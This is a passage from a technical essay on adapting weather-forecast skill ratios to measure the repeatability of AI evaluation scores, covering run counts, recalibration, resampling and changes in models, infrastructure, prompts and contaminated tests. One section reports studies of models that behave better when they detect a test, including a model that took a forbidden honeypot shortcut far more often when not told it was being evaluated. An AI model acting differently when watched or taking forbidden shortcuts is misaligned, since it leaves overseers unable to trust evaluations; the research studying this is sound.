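This is the best linear correction, and the best of any kind if pass rates follow a beta distribution. At K = 5 the weight w is 5/6, so if the suite average is 50 percent, an item that passed all five runs has about a 92 percent chance of passing the next one. The recalibrated forecasts account for a share Qw = 5/12 of the variance in the next result, which leaves a noise share of 7/12, or 0.58. The naive RSS is 0.40/0.58, or 0.69.

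| Runs per item | Noise share, issued | Noise share, recalibrated | Naive RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The model did not change between the runs and the outcome, though a team that saw 0.69 might conclude that it had become less predictable. The five-run forecast is overconfident, because it gives 100 percent where the true chance is 92 percent, but more runs would fix that. At five runs the naive RSS lies between 0.67 and 0.80 for every value of Q, so the result hardly depends on the suite. Multiplying the plug-in entropy by K/(K − 1) corrects only the numerator and gives 0.86.

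### The Spearman–Brown formula

The weight w is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychometricians have used since 1910 to predict how much more repeatable a test becomes when they lengthen it. The same expression appears in climate science, in the corrections Roberts set out in November 2026 for estimating the ratio of predictable components (RPC) from finite ensembles.

The variance of an average of N ensemble members is the signal variance plus 1/N of the noise variance, so an unbiased estimate of the signal is

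signal variance = variance of ensemble mean − (average variance within cases) / N.

The within-case variance needs the divisor N − 1. Dividing the signal variance by the variance of the ensemble mean gives a factor γ, and if r is the correlation between the signal and a single member,

γ = Nr² / (1 + (N − 1)r²).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula with r² in place of Q. The original RPC formula from 2014 counts the leftover noise as signal, so its result is too low by a factor of γ. A 2022 revision corrected only the model's side of the ratio, so its result is still too low by a factor of √γ. With 25 members and an r of 0.2, the original formula gives 51 percent of the true value and the revision gives 71 percent.

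Bröcker and colleagues' published figures for the SEAS5 winter forecasts imply a γ of about 0.53, so nearly half the variance of the ensemble mean is leftover noise. Removing that noise would raise the RPC from 1.18 to about 2.2. But 29 winters are too few to estimate either number precisely enough to settle the argument about the North Atlantic.

Roberts's correction carries over to AI evaluations under the Brier score. No published work appears to have done this, so the following version is a proposal. Let S be the unbiased signal variance across items, with runs as members, and let C be the covariance across items between the pass rate and the outcome. Then

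Q = S / (variance of single runs)

R = C² / (S × variance of outcomes)

corrected RSS = (1 − Q) / (1 − R).

The number of runs doesn't affect the expected value of C or S. If the outcome is another run, C equals S, so R equals Q and the ratio is 1 for any K of two or more. In the earlier example where a new prompt changed pass rates from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, S is 0.16, C is 0.08 and both variances are 0.25. The corrected RSS is 0.36/0.84, or 0.43, the same as with exact pass rates.

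Estimates of S can be negative, and estimates of R can exceed 1. When the true signal is zero, an unbiased estimator of S must sometimes go negative, or its average would be too high. Some studies and at least one software package for forecasters clip such values to the possible range. Roberts argues for reporting them unclipped, as evidence that the data cannot resolve the signal. On a suite of 100 coin flips with two runs each, the estimated noise share has a standard deviation of about 0.10 and exceeds 1 about half the time. Clipping those values to 1 would lower the average estimate to 0.96, wrongly suggesting a little signal.

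### Holding out one run

The corrected formula works only for squared error. Roberts and Vitart removed the ensemble-size bias from the RPC with a different method that extends to any proper scoring rule. They correlate each member with the average of the other N − 1 members, and they also use an average of N − 1 members for the correlation with the real weather. Both correlations then contain the same amount of leftover noise.

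For an AI evaluation, the equivalent would be to set aside one run per item and build the forecast from the other K − 1. The evaluator recalibrates that forecast against the run set aside, and separately against the outcome, using the same method both times. After repeating this with each run set aside in turn, the evaluator averages the penalties and divides each average by its own baseline entropy:

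held-out RSS = (penalty against held-out runs / baseline entropy of runs) / (penalty against outcomes / baseline entropy of outcomes).

If runs and outcome are exchangeable, swapping the held-out run with the outcome doesn't change any probabilities, so the ratio's numerator and denominator have the same expected value at every K. In the suite with a Q of 0.5, both expected values are 0.75 with two runs and 0.60 with five, so their ratio is 1 in each case. A small bias remains because the evaluator divides one average by another, but it shrinks as the number of items grows. With very many runs, the numerator no longer needs recalibration, and the formula becomes Bröcker and Bach's RSS.

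The held-out RSS does depend on K when there is a real mismatch. With straight-line recalibration, the new-prompt example gives 0.66 with two runs and 0.51 with five, and approaches 0.43 as K grows. Using few runs therefore makes a real change look smaller than it is, but no longer makes a change appear where there is none. The RPC doesn't have this problem because leftover noise shrinks both of its correlations by the same factor. Held-out ratios are comparable only when K is the same.

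### Fair scores for small ensembles

Ordinary scoring rules can also give a small ensemble a better score for misrepresenting the true pass rate. Suppose an item's true pass rate is 0.7 and the forecast comes from two runs. If both runs are sampled at the true pass rate, the expected Brier score is 0.21 × 1.5, or 0.315. Two fake runs that always pass would have an expected score of 0.30, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

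Forecasters call a score fair if honest draws do best on average, however few there are. The fair Brier score subtracts an estimate of the penalty that comes from having only K runs:

fair Brier score = (y − c/K)² − (c/K)(1 − c/K) / (K − 1).

The honest runs now average 0.21, the score they would get from an unlimited ensemble, and the fake ones stay at 0.30.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) needs a similar correction. Its entropy is half the average gap between two draws, but the plug-in estimate also pairs each run with itself. Those pairs have a gap of zero, so they shrink the estimate by the same factor of (K − 1)/K. For Hy4-Preview's three passes through *Accelerate Bench*, the plug-in entropy is 1.7 points, and leaving out the self-pairs raises it to 2.5.

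The logarithmic score has no exact correction, because its entropy isn't a polynomial in p. Its bias is also often larger than the Brier score's. For an item with a 90 percent pass rate, the plug-in entropy from five runs is on average a third too low with the logarithmic score and a fifth too low with the Brier score. With few runs, the held-out method is the safer way to use the logarithmic score.

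A calibration check compares an ensemble's spread with the squared error of its mean, and it needs its own adjustment. To make the comparison fair, Roberts and Vitart multiply the plug-in variance by (K + 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. With five runs the factor is 1.5, so without it a perfectly calibrated ensemble would look badly overconfident.

### Recalibration can fit noise

Every version of the RSS relies on an estimated recalibration, and a flexible method can fit chance variation as if it were a pattern. When Roberts and Vitart calibrated daily forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, their estimated correction to the signal ranged from about 0.6 to about 1.9, depending on how many days ahead they were forecasting. They attribute this variation to overfitting, which carried sampling noise from the observations into the calibrated forecasts.

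Suppose a team has 30 items with five runs each. The team could recalibrate the six possible pass rates, from 0/5 to 5/5, with a lookup table of how often items with each pass rate succeeded on the outcome run. Fitting six numbers to 30 results makes the remaining noise look about 17 percent too small and inflates the RSS by about 21 percent. Fitting a straight line instead inflates it by only about 4 percent. With 500 items, the lookup table inflates the RSS by only about 1 percent. These figures assume equal noise at every pass rate, which is a simplification.

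Overfitting raises the RSS and too few runs lower the naive version, so the two errors can cancel and leave a reassuring value near 1. To avoid this, a team can fit the recalibration on some items and score it on others. It should use the actual penalty on the new items rather than the forecast's entropy, because an overfitted forecast has low entropy but makes larger errors than that entropy implies. Bröcker and Bach use entropies in their ratio, but note that the entropy and penalty versions differ when recalibration is imperfect.

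Their log-odds fit for yes-or-no results limits forecasts to between 0.01 and 0.99, but those limits are too extreme when K is small. If pass rates follow a beta distribution in the suite with a Q of 0.5 and an average score of 50 percent, an item that has passed all five runs fails the next one about 8 percent of the time. Adding half a pass and half a failure to every item's count before fitting gives exactly that failure probability here and keeps the log-odds finite on any suite.

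### Resampling items and families of items

A single ratio needs an error range. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* says the bootstrap is unnecessary for a plain average score but allows it for complicated estimators, and the RSS is one. The evaluator should resample whole items, keeping each item's runs and outcome together. Treating 500 items with ten runs each as 5,000 independent results would make the error range far too narrow.

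Items can also be related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* compares ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for questions that share a passage or a source. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. The clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into many languages, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

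The remedy is to resample whole clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples each question together with all of its paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. If so, correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles paired and clustered comparisons of scores, and it takes as input the same table of item results that the RSS needs.

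Resampling does not make a very small suite reliable. Roberts and Vitart found that bootstrap intervals for the RPC raise too many false alarms with fewer than about 50 cases, and that larger ensembles can make the problem worse by narrowing the intervals further. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual normal-distribution error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. One of its examples is a tool-use test with 20 questions. A model that answers every question on such a test correctly gets an ordinary standard error of zero, as if it could never fail. But Wang accepts the normal approximation above about 100 questions. Because the RSS is a ratio calculated from several uncertain averages, the stricter advice seems wiser for it.

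### Setting a threshold

When nothing is wrong, chance produces ratios centred on 1, so an alarm set at 1 goes off about half the time. In Bröcker and Bach's synthetic archives, the cutoffs that kept false alarms to about 2.5 percent were 1.11 for the RPC, 1.08 for the CRPS version and 1.05 for the logarithmic version. These cutoffs depend on the statistic and the design of the archive, so they don't establish a general cutoff.

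A cutoff can be calculated from each dataset. Roberts and Vitart treat one ensemble member as the real weather, recalculate the RPC, and repeat this with other members. The results show what values a perfectly calibrated system would produce with the same number of cases. For two versions of the North Atlantic index, averaged over days 16 to 45, between 3.4 and 7.6 percent of these ratios exceeded the one calculated with the real weather. The bootstrap intervals for the same forecasts excluded 1, which made the evidence of a mismatch look a little stronger.

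AI evaluators can do the same thing with less effort. For each item, they pool the K runs with the outcome, choose at random which result to treat as the outcome, and recalculate the held-out RSS. Repeating this a thousand times gives the ratio's distribution when the outcome is just another run. They can then compare the real ratio with both tails of that distribution, since a value far below 1 matters as much as one far above it. If something affects every item in a run, such as a server fault, they have to swap whole runs instead of shuffling each item separately. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a related safeguard, comparing two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be due to chance.

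### Runs remove bias, items add precision

Suppose a suite has a Q of 0.5, an average score of 50 percent, five forecast runs per item and one outcome run. If pass rates follow a beta distribution and the recalibration is exact, the held-out RSS has a true value of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.14 with 100 items or 0.06 with 500. Unlimited forecast runs would leave the 0.14 unchanged, because the uncertainty comes mostly from having a single outcome per item. With that many forecast runs, four outcomes per item would halve the standard deviation.

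Under the same assumptions, detecting a true ratio of 0.8 with 80 percent probability at the 5 percent significance level takes about 370 items, and detecting a ratio of 0.9 takes about 1,500. Many agent suites are smaller than that, so they could detect only large mismatches. Roberts and Vitart likewise suggest that adding start dates can help more than adding ensemble members.

Comparing the average scores of two agents is a different task with its own sample sizes. If n is the number of runs per agent, σ the standard deviation of run totals and Δ the gap to detect, Bjarnason and colleagues use

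n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

for the same significance level and power. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36 runs per agent, and a gain of 2 points takes nine. Across the standard deviations they observed, the requirement for 1 point ranges from eight runs to 51.

The total number of attempts matters more here than how a team divides them between runs and items. Nine runs of 500 items make 4,500 attempts, so a 100-item suite with the same noise share and average score would need 45 runs to detect the same 2-point gain.

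These counts cover only chance on the fixed set of items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula that also allows for the choice of questions:

number of items = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / Δ².

Here ω² is the variance across items of the true gap between the models, σ_A² and σ_B² are their average item entropies under the Brier score, and K is the number of runs each model gets. With no noise between runs and an ω² of 1/9, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 items. (The paper derives 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, but that correlation gives 1/12, or about 730 items.)

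In another of its examples, with 198 items and an ω² of 1/9, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6. Extra runs help more when the models being compared are very similar. For Wang's two training runs from one checkpoint, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the standard error from inconsistent answers. Averaging 36 answers per question would shrink the total error to about a quarter of what it is with one answer.

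### A procedure for one suite

The following steps put these corrections together for pass/fail items. The procedure is a proposal and still needs testing on real suites.

1. Before running anything, write down what may vary between runs, what counts as the outcome, which scoring rule applies and how to recalibrate. Identify clusters of related items.
2. Run a pilot on a random sample of whole clusters, with at least five runs per item. Estimate the noise share from the pairs of runs that disagree.
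3. Simulate suites with that noise share and different numbers of items, runs and outcomes. Choose a design that would detect the smallest mismatch that matters. If the items cannot support it, settle for a larger mismatch or write more items.
4. Collect the same number of forecast runs for every item, preferably five or more, and several outcome runs where the budget allows. Interleave the two kinds of run unless the comparison is between different dates. Save every item-level result, including unfinished attempts.
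5. Calculate the unbiased item entropy, the baseline entropies of the runs and the outcomes, and the signal variance S. Report negative or impossible values as they are. If S is not clearly above zero, report the noise share and stop there.
6. Divide the clusters into five groups. Fit a two-parameter recalibration on four groups and score it on the fifth, rotating until every group has had its turn. Do this for the held-out runs and for the outcomes, then calculate the held-out RSS.
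7. Bootstrap whole clusters at least 1,000 times, repeating the recalibration each time. Keep copies of the same cluster in the same group, or the test data will leak into the fit.
8. Shuffle the runs and outcomes within each item at least 1,000 times, repeating step 6 each time. Call the ratio unusual only if it falls in the outer 2.5 percent of either tail.
9. Run the whole analysis on a simulated coin-flip suite, where it should find no signal, and on real runs with a deliberately altered prompt that is known to change the results. If it misses the altered prompt, an ordinary ratio on the real outcome means little.
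10. Publish the ratio with its interval and its place among the shuffled values, along with the entropies, the calibration error and the numbers of items, clusters, forecast runs and outcome runs. Release the item-level results so that others can try a different scoring rule or recalibration.

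## What if the model, the setup or the test changes between runs?

A rerun may take place weeks after the original runs. By then the model, the computers, the grading or the test may have changed, and the ratio of skill scores (RSS) will also reflect those changes.

A process is stationary if its probabilities do not change over the period studied. For the RSS, every pair of forecast and outcome should come from the same joint distribution. Bröcker and Bach don't state this requirement, but their method depends on it. They fit one recalibration to the whole archive, which assumes that a given forecast corresponds to the same outcome probabilities throughout. Their bootstrap also redraws the pairs in any order, which assumes that the year makes no difference.

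The 29 winters from 1981 to 2009 may fail this requirement because the climate and the observations used to start each forecast changed over those years. Each winter happens only once, so nobody can rerun 1981 under the conditions of 2009. A single ratio for all 29 winters averages over these changes.

A team can often run all 500 items of an AI suite in a day, with one model and one setup, so problematic changes usually happen between the forecast runs and the outcome runs. If the forecast runs take place in March and the outcome runs in April, anything that changed in between can affect all 500 pairs at once. Resampling the items won't reveal this, because every resampled suite contains the same change. The interval around the RSS may be narrow and still apply only to those two dates.

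In *A hypothesis on ergodicity and the signal-to-noise paradox* (2024), Daniel Brener argues that an ensemble mean is the most likely path of the weather only if the ensemble is very large, the averaging period is very long, and the members are exchangeable, with distributions that have stopped changing. He illustrates this with a Galton board, on which balls drop through rows of pegs. If the gaps are uneven, balls can get stuck in one region. On a short board they have no time to escape, so their final positions don't show the full range of possibilities. A 90-day winter may likewise be too short when the atmosphere tends to settle into a few persistent patterns. Brener offers this as a conjecture that might explain part of the paradox in North Atlantic forecasts.

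Similarly, repeated runs of an AI model in a single afternoon all sample that afternoon's conditions, so adding more runs gives little information about how the model will perform next month.

### A model that changes under the same name

A hosted model can get worse without a change of name. Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 gave lower-quality responses to some requests from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August 2025. An update to the inference stack, the software that runs the model, caused the problem, and Anthropic reversed the update. Willison notes that Anthropic has said it does not change a released model's weights, the numbers learned in training, without changing the version number, but this doesn't cover changes to the software around the weights.

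The fault lasted 56.5 hours. A team that made one short run a week, at a random time, would have had about a one in three chance of testing the model during the fault. With one run a month, the chance would have been about 8 percent.

How such a fault changes the RSS depends on which items it affects. The table uses the earlier suite in which half the items have a pass rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1. The forecasts come from before the fault and the outcomes from after it.

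| Fault | New pass rates | New average | RSS, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of passes turn into failures at random | 0.72 and 0.08 | 40% | 0.63 |
| The model can no longer pass the hard items | 0.9 and 0 | 45% | 1.98 |
| Both groups get worse, the hard items relatively more | 0.8 and 0.014 | 41% | 1.00 |

Random failures make the easy items less predictable, which pushes the RSS below 1. If the hard items start to fail every time, the outcomes become more predictable than the forecasts implied, and the RSS rises to almost 2. In the last row the two effects cancel, so the RSS does not change even though the model loses nine points. An evaluator looking for degradation should check the average score and the calibration error first.

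### Memory limits and server conditions

A coding agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a suite of command-line tasks. The researchers kept the model, the agent software and the tasks the same and tried six resource settings. Scores were 6 percentage points higher with no resource cap than under the strictest setting, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the suite's recommended resources. That difference equals the largest gap Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs under identical conditions, though on a different suite.

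Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut infrastructure errors from 5.8 to 2.1 percent. The score changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points, because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. A memory limit can therefore favour one model over another. On one statistical task, some models start by installing large data-science packages, which exhausts the memory under strict limits. Writing the mathematics from scratch would avoid the problem.

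If crashes hit only attempts that would have failed anyway, the RSS stays at 1. If they hit attempts at random, the example suite gives an RSS of about 1.17 when the crash rate is 5.8 percent in the forecast runs and 0.5 percent in the outcome runs, or about 0.85 if those rates are swapped. Memory that makes new methods possible can move the RSS in either direction, because it changes the pass rates of only some items.

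The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. If about half of the uncertainty in those results was noise, as in the earlier estimates, this difference has a standard error of about one point. The SWE-bench result is therefore much weaker evidence than the Terminal-Bench one, although scores rose with each increase in memory.

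Segato also reports that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, but the team did not measure this formally. Segato advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. Terminal-Bench has since used the same approach to set the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

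Infrastructure difficulties can even change which items are scored. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that they led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models. A score of 70 percent on 477 problems could mean anything from 66.8 to 71.4 percent on all 500. The RSS can't account for the missing 23, since it uses only items with both a forecast and an outcome.

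### Prompts, agent software and judges

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the default reasoning effort was medium instead of high.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour.
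- From 16 to 20 April, an added instruction limited the length of the model's messages.

The model names stayed the same, and the changes did not affect the API, the interface through which other software calls the models. A team testing Claude Opus 4.6 through the API would therefore have found nothing wrong, while a team testing Claude Code would have encountered at least five combinations of these settings in 47 days.

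Ordinary testing had missed the problems. The length limit passed several weeks of internal tests before release. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3 percent drop. An automated benchmark would probably never trigger the second problem, because it wouldn't leave a session idle for an hour. It could therefore give an RSS of 1 between any two dates even if that problem had made the product worse for real users.

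A changed prompt can raise or lower the RSS. The new prompt in the earlier example lowered it to 0.43, but a prompt that makes the model more consistent on each item would raise it above 1.

Changing the judge can also change the RSS, even when the tested model stays the same. Suppose a new judge model reverses 5 percent of the verdicts at random. The example suite's pass rates become 0.86 and 0.14, its average stays at 50 percent, and the RSS falls to 0.75. If the team later switches from that erratic judge to an accurate one, the RSS is 1.34.

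A change in the grading rule can have a much larger effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 tasks. One model submitted work on every attempt, but an external check found that only 44 percent of its attempts solved the task. A grader that accepted every submission would give that model a score of 100 percent, and there would be no variation to use in calculating a noise share.

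Judges with plausible standards can also disagree about which tasks in a test are broken. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher, who made the final decision, labelled 200 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro as broken. Software engineers who reviewed the same flagged tasks labelled 249 as broken. A team that removed the broken tasks would end up with a different test depending on which group's labels it used.

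Repairs to a suite have similar effects. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the corrected tasks as version 2.1. Scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). If each agent is a case, recalibration corrects for any rise that all the agents share, so the RSS could stay near 1 even though scores from the two versions are not comparable. The paper also notes that a test's environment can drift after release as the outside software it relies on changes, so the test may differ between runs even if no one edits an item.

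### Items that leak into training data

If test items appear in a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model may remember the answers. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified was contaminated and had design flaws, and that it no longer meaningfully measured software development ability. Bjarnason and colleagues' measurements on that suite still show how repeatable the scores are, but are much less useful as evidence of how well the agents would handle unfamiliar software.

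OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after its audit suggested that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The AI-assisted review found that 23.3 percent of the tasks had faults other than overly lenient tests, such as missing requirements or tests that rejected correct work, and the human review implies a figure of 24.7 percent. On either figure, a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed some of these tasks. It may have guessed the unstated requirements or learned the original solutions in training, since the tasks come from the history of existing software projects. OpenAI published no contamination figures to help decide between these explanations.

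The effect of a leak on the RSS depends on when it happens. Suppose half of the items in each group of the example suite leak before the forecast runs, and the model always passes them. The average rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the noise share falls from 0.36 to 0.24. Another run produces the same pattern, so the RSS is exactly 1. The contaminated suite therefore looks better than the clean one by every measure based on reruns.

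If the outcome instead comes from newly written items of the same difficulty, one for each old item, the RSS falls to 0.35, because the forecasts give a 100 percent chance of success on the counterpart of every leaked item but the model passes only half of those counterparts. The ratio also falls, to 0.46, if items leak between the forecast runs and the outcome runs, for example when a developer trains a new version on them. If every item has leaked before the outcome runs and the model passes them all, the ratio is undefined.

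*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists three conditions for treating a pass as evidence of capability. The benchmark must resemble the intended work, the solution must not depend on earlier exposure to the answer, and the grader must reject incorrect results. Repeated runs on the same items cannot show whether any of these conditions holds.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it classifies its input as a test. Its test runs can then agree closely and still be poor forecasts of its behaviour in use.

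In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in real use at OpenAI. The evaluations were long tasks in which an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models had lower success rates in the evaluations than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing.

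The researchers then told the models that the agent was being evaluated, which had no significant effect. But naming the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions. This suggests that recognising a test matters less than guessing its purpose, and a model that guesses wrong can look less safe than it is.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 behaved better when told it was in a test. The experiment used a honeypot, an environment that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent after the author added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The author spent a couple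 of days on the work and calls it very tentative. The result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line mentioned the test and also hinted at its purpose.

The RSS could miss such a shift. If every item in a suite had a 7 percent shortcut rate in testing and a 34 percent rate in use, the ratio would be 1, as it is for any suite of identical coin flips. But under the Brier rule, the forecasts' self-score would be 0.07 and their actual expected score 0.30. An evaluator with outcomes from real use could detect the shift from the calibration error.

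More realistic tests may help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a simulated setting built at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In April 2026, none of the tested models could reliably distinguish its records from real deployment data, but newer models may be able to.

Evaluators also look in the text a model writes while reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test. This may be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. If a model's written reasoning never mentions a test, that is only weak evidence that the model has not recognised one.

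### Retesting only the failures

An evaluator can create an apparent improvement by choosing which items to run again. Suppose every item in a suite has a pass rate of 0.5, so about half fail on the first run. If the evaluator adjusts the prompt and reruns only the failures, the score on those items rises from 0 to about 50 percent, even if the adjustment did nothing.

If the same model retries the items it failed on any suite, its expected score on them equals its error-incoherence, which is the noise share multiplied by the average score. This is 18 percent for the suite with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and 13 to 15 percent for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, based on the earlier five-attempt estimates. A developer who fixed something and then saw 15 percent of the old failures pass would have no evidence that the fix had worked.

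Removing items that a model always passes has the same effect, but milder. Suppose a team runs the example suite three times and drops every item the model passed all three times. On the remaining items, the model averaged 21 percent over those runs. The same model averages 27 percent on a fresh run, because some of the remaining items are easy ones that it had failed by chance.

Benchmark maintainers have good reasons to remove easy tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* describes a task set that changes as agents get better at it, and the latest version removed eight of 74 tasks and revised 20. The bias from choosing tasks based on past results is small if the maintainers judge each task from many attempts by several agents. Scores on the new set should still come from new runs, because recalculating old scores on the remaining tasks would make earlier results look too low.

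Keeping only the items a model failed also makes the ratio unreliable. If the forecast comes only from the run used to select those items, every forecast is zero and the self-skill score is undefined. If it comes from several runs including that one, the forecasts are too low. Using new runs for the forecast brings the expected RSS back to 1, but the suite is still noisier than before. In the example suite, one round of selection raises the noise share from 0.36 to 0.61 because the remaining items are more alike.

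### A design with separate sessions

An evaluator can collect three outcomes for each item to find out how much a result depends on the date and how much on a deliberate change. A session here means a short period of testing under one recorded setup.

1. In the first session, make the forecast runs and one extra run. The extra run is the same-session outcome.
2. In a second session, at least a week later, make another run with the same setup. This is the later-session outcome.
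3. Also in the second session, make a run with the changed setup, such as a new prompt. Alternate these runs with those in step 2 so that both face the same server conditions.

The evaluator then calculates an RSS for each outcome, using the same forecasts and recalibration method. No published study appears to have used this design with the RSS, so the numbers below are invented. In the first session, items in one group have a pass rate of 0.9 and items in the other have a pass rate of 0.1. By the second session, one in eight items from each group has swapped pass rates with an item from the other group.

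| Outcome | Recalibrated forecasts | Noise share after recalibration | RSS, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Later session, same setup | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Later session, new prompt | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.43 |

The signal share, which is one minus the noise share, fell by 0.28 between the sessions and by another 0.20 with the new prompt. Without the middle row, an evaluator would blame the prompt for the whole drop from 1.00 to 0.43. The average score is 50 percent in every row.

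Two additions help the team find what changed between sessions. The team can save the answers from the first session and have the judge grade them again in the second. If the verdicts change more than they do when the judge regrades answers on the same day, the judge has probably changed. The team can also run a second model in both sessions, using downloaded weights on its own fixed hardware. If both models' results shift, the cause is probably something they share, such as the test environment or the agent software. If only the results from the provider's model shift, the provider probably caused the change.

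Even then, an outside evaluator can't tell whether the provider changed the weights, the inference software or the hardware. The evaluator also can't tell from two sessions whether a difference is unusual. Shuffling runs within items can show that the sessions differ by more than the chance variation between single runs, but ordinary sessions may routinely differ by that much. Adding items doesn't solve this, because the sample size for that question is the number of sessions. If a team flags a new session only when it is more extreme than all the earlier ones, it needs 19 earlier sessions under an unchanged setup to keep the false-alarm rate at 5 percent. Short faults can also fall between sessions. Weekly testing could easily have missed the four days in April when Claude Code had its length limit.

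A leak of test items before the first session affects every outcome in the design equally, and so does a model's tendency to behave differently in tests. The evaluator needs newly written items to find the leak and records of decisions in real use to find the difference in behaviour. Outside evaluators rarely have those records. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the difference directly.

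## When is there no well-defined forecast to score?

The ratio of skill scores (RSS) can be applied to some AI evaluations without adaptation, because the AI system already answers with a probability and the outcome is a real event. In Metaculus' *FutureEval* tournaments, developers enter bots that forecast the answers to questions in fields such as science, health and geopolitics. Each question is a case, the bot's probability is the forecast, and what happens is the outcome. A bot as cautious as the earlier rain forecaster would have an RSS of 2.33 under the Brier score.

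The contests measure who forecasts better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The points are 100 times the natural logarithm of the professionals' probability for what happened divided by the bots' probability for it. A lead of 0.26 points is like giving the actual outcome 60.2 percent instead of 60. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points, which is like giving it 60 percent instead of 49.

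Those scores don't show whether the bots' probabilities are too cautious or too bold. An analyst could find out by calculating the RSS from the individual forecasts, but each event happens only once. A perfectly calibrated bot could easily get a ratio between 0.7 and 1.3, based on the earlier estimates for 100 items and a noise share of one half.

A good ratio would also not show where a forecast came from. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, although the human forecasts date from 2024 and the comparison relies on extrapolation. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has explored whether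 the top systems forecast independently or just aggregate market prices. The RSS could not settle this, because a bot that copied a calibrated market price would get a ratio of 1 without adding any information.

### Repeated forecasts are not repeated events

Metaculus's own bots forecast each question five times and submit an aggregate. Each of the five answers is already a full forecast, such as a probability of 0.7, so the differences among them show only how consistent the bot is. The answers don't form an ensemble like those used in weather forecasting, where each member is one possible outcome, such as one possible winter.

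Suppose a bot is asked five times whether a bill will pass and gives chances of 60, 65, 70, 70 and 75 percent. The variance of these answers is about 0.003. Their average is 0.68, and an event with that probability has a Brier entropy of 0.22. An analyst who used the variance as the noise would understate it by a factor of almost 70. If the bot answered 68 percent every time, the variance would be zero, but whether the bill passes would be just as uncertain.

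The right method is to combine the answers into one probability and calculate its entropy. Averaging the answers also improves the forecast slightly, because the Brier score of the average is lower than the average of their individual Brier scores by exactly the variance of the answers (here calculated by dividing by five).

### Four forecasts of the same result

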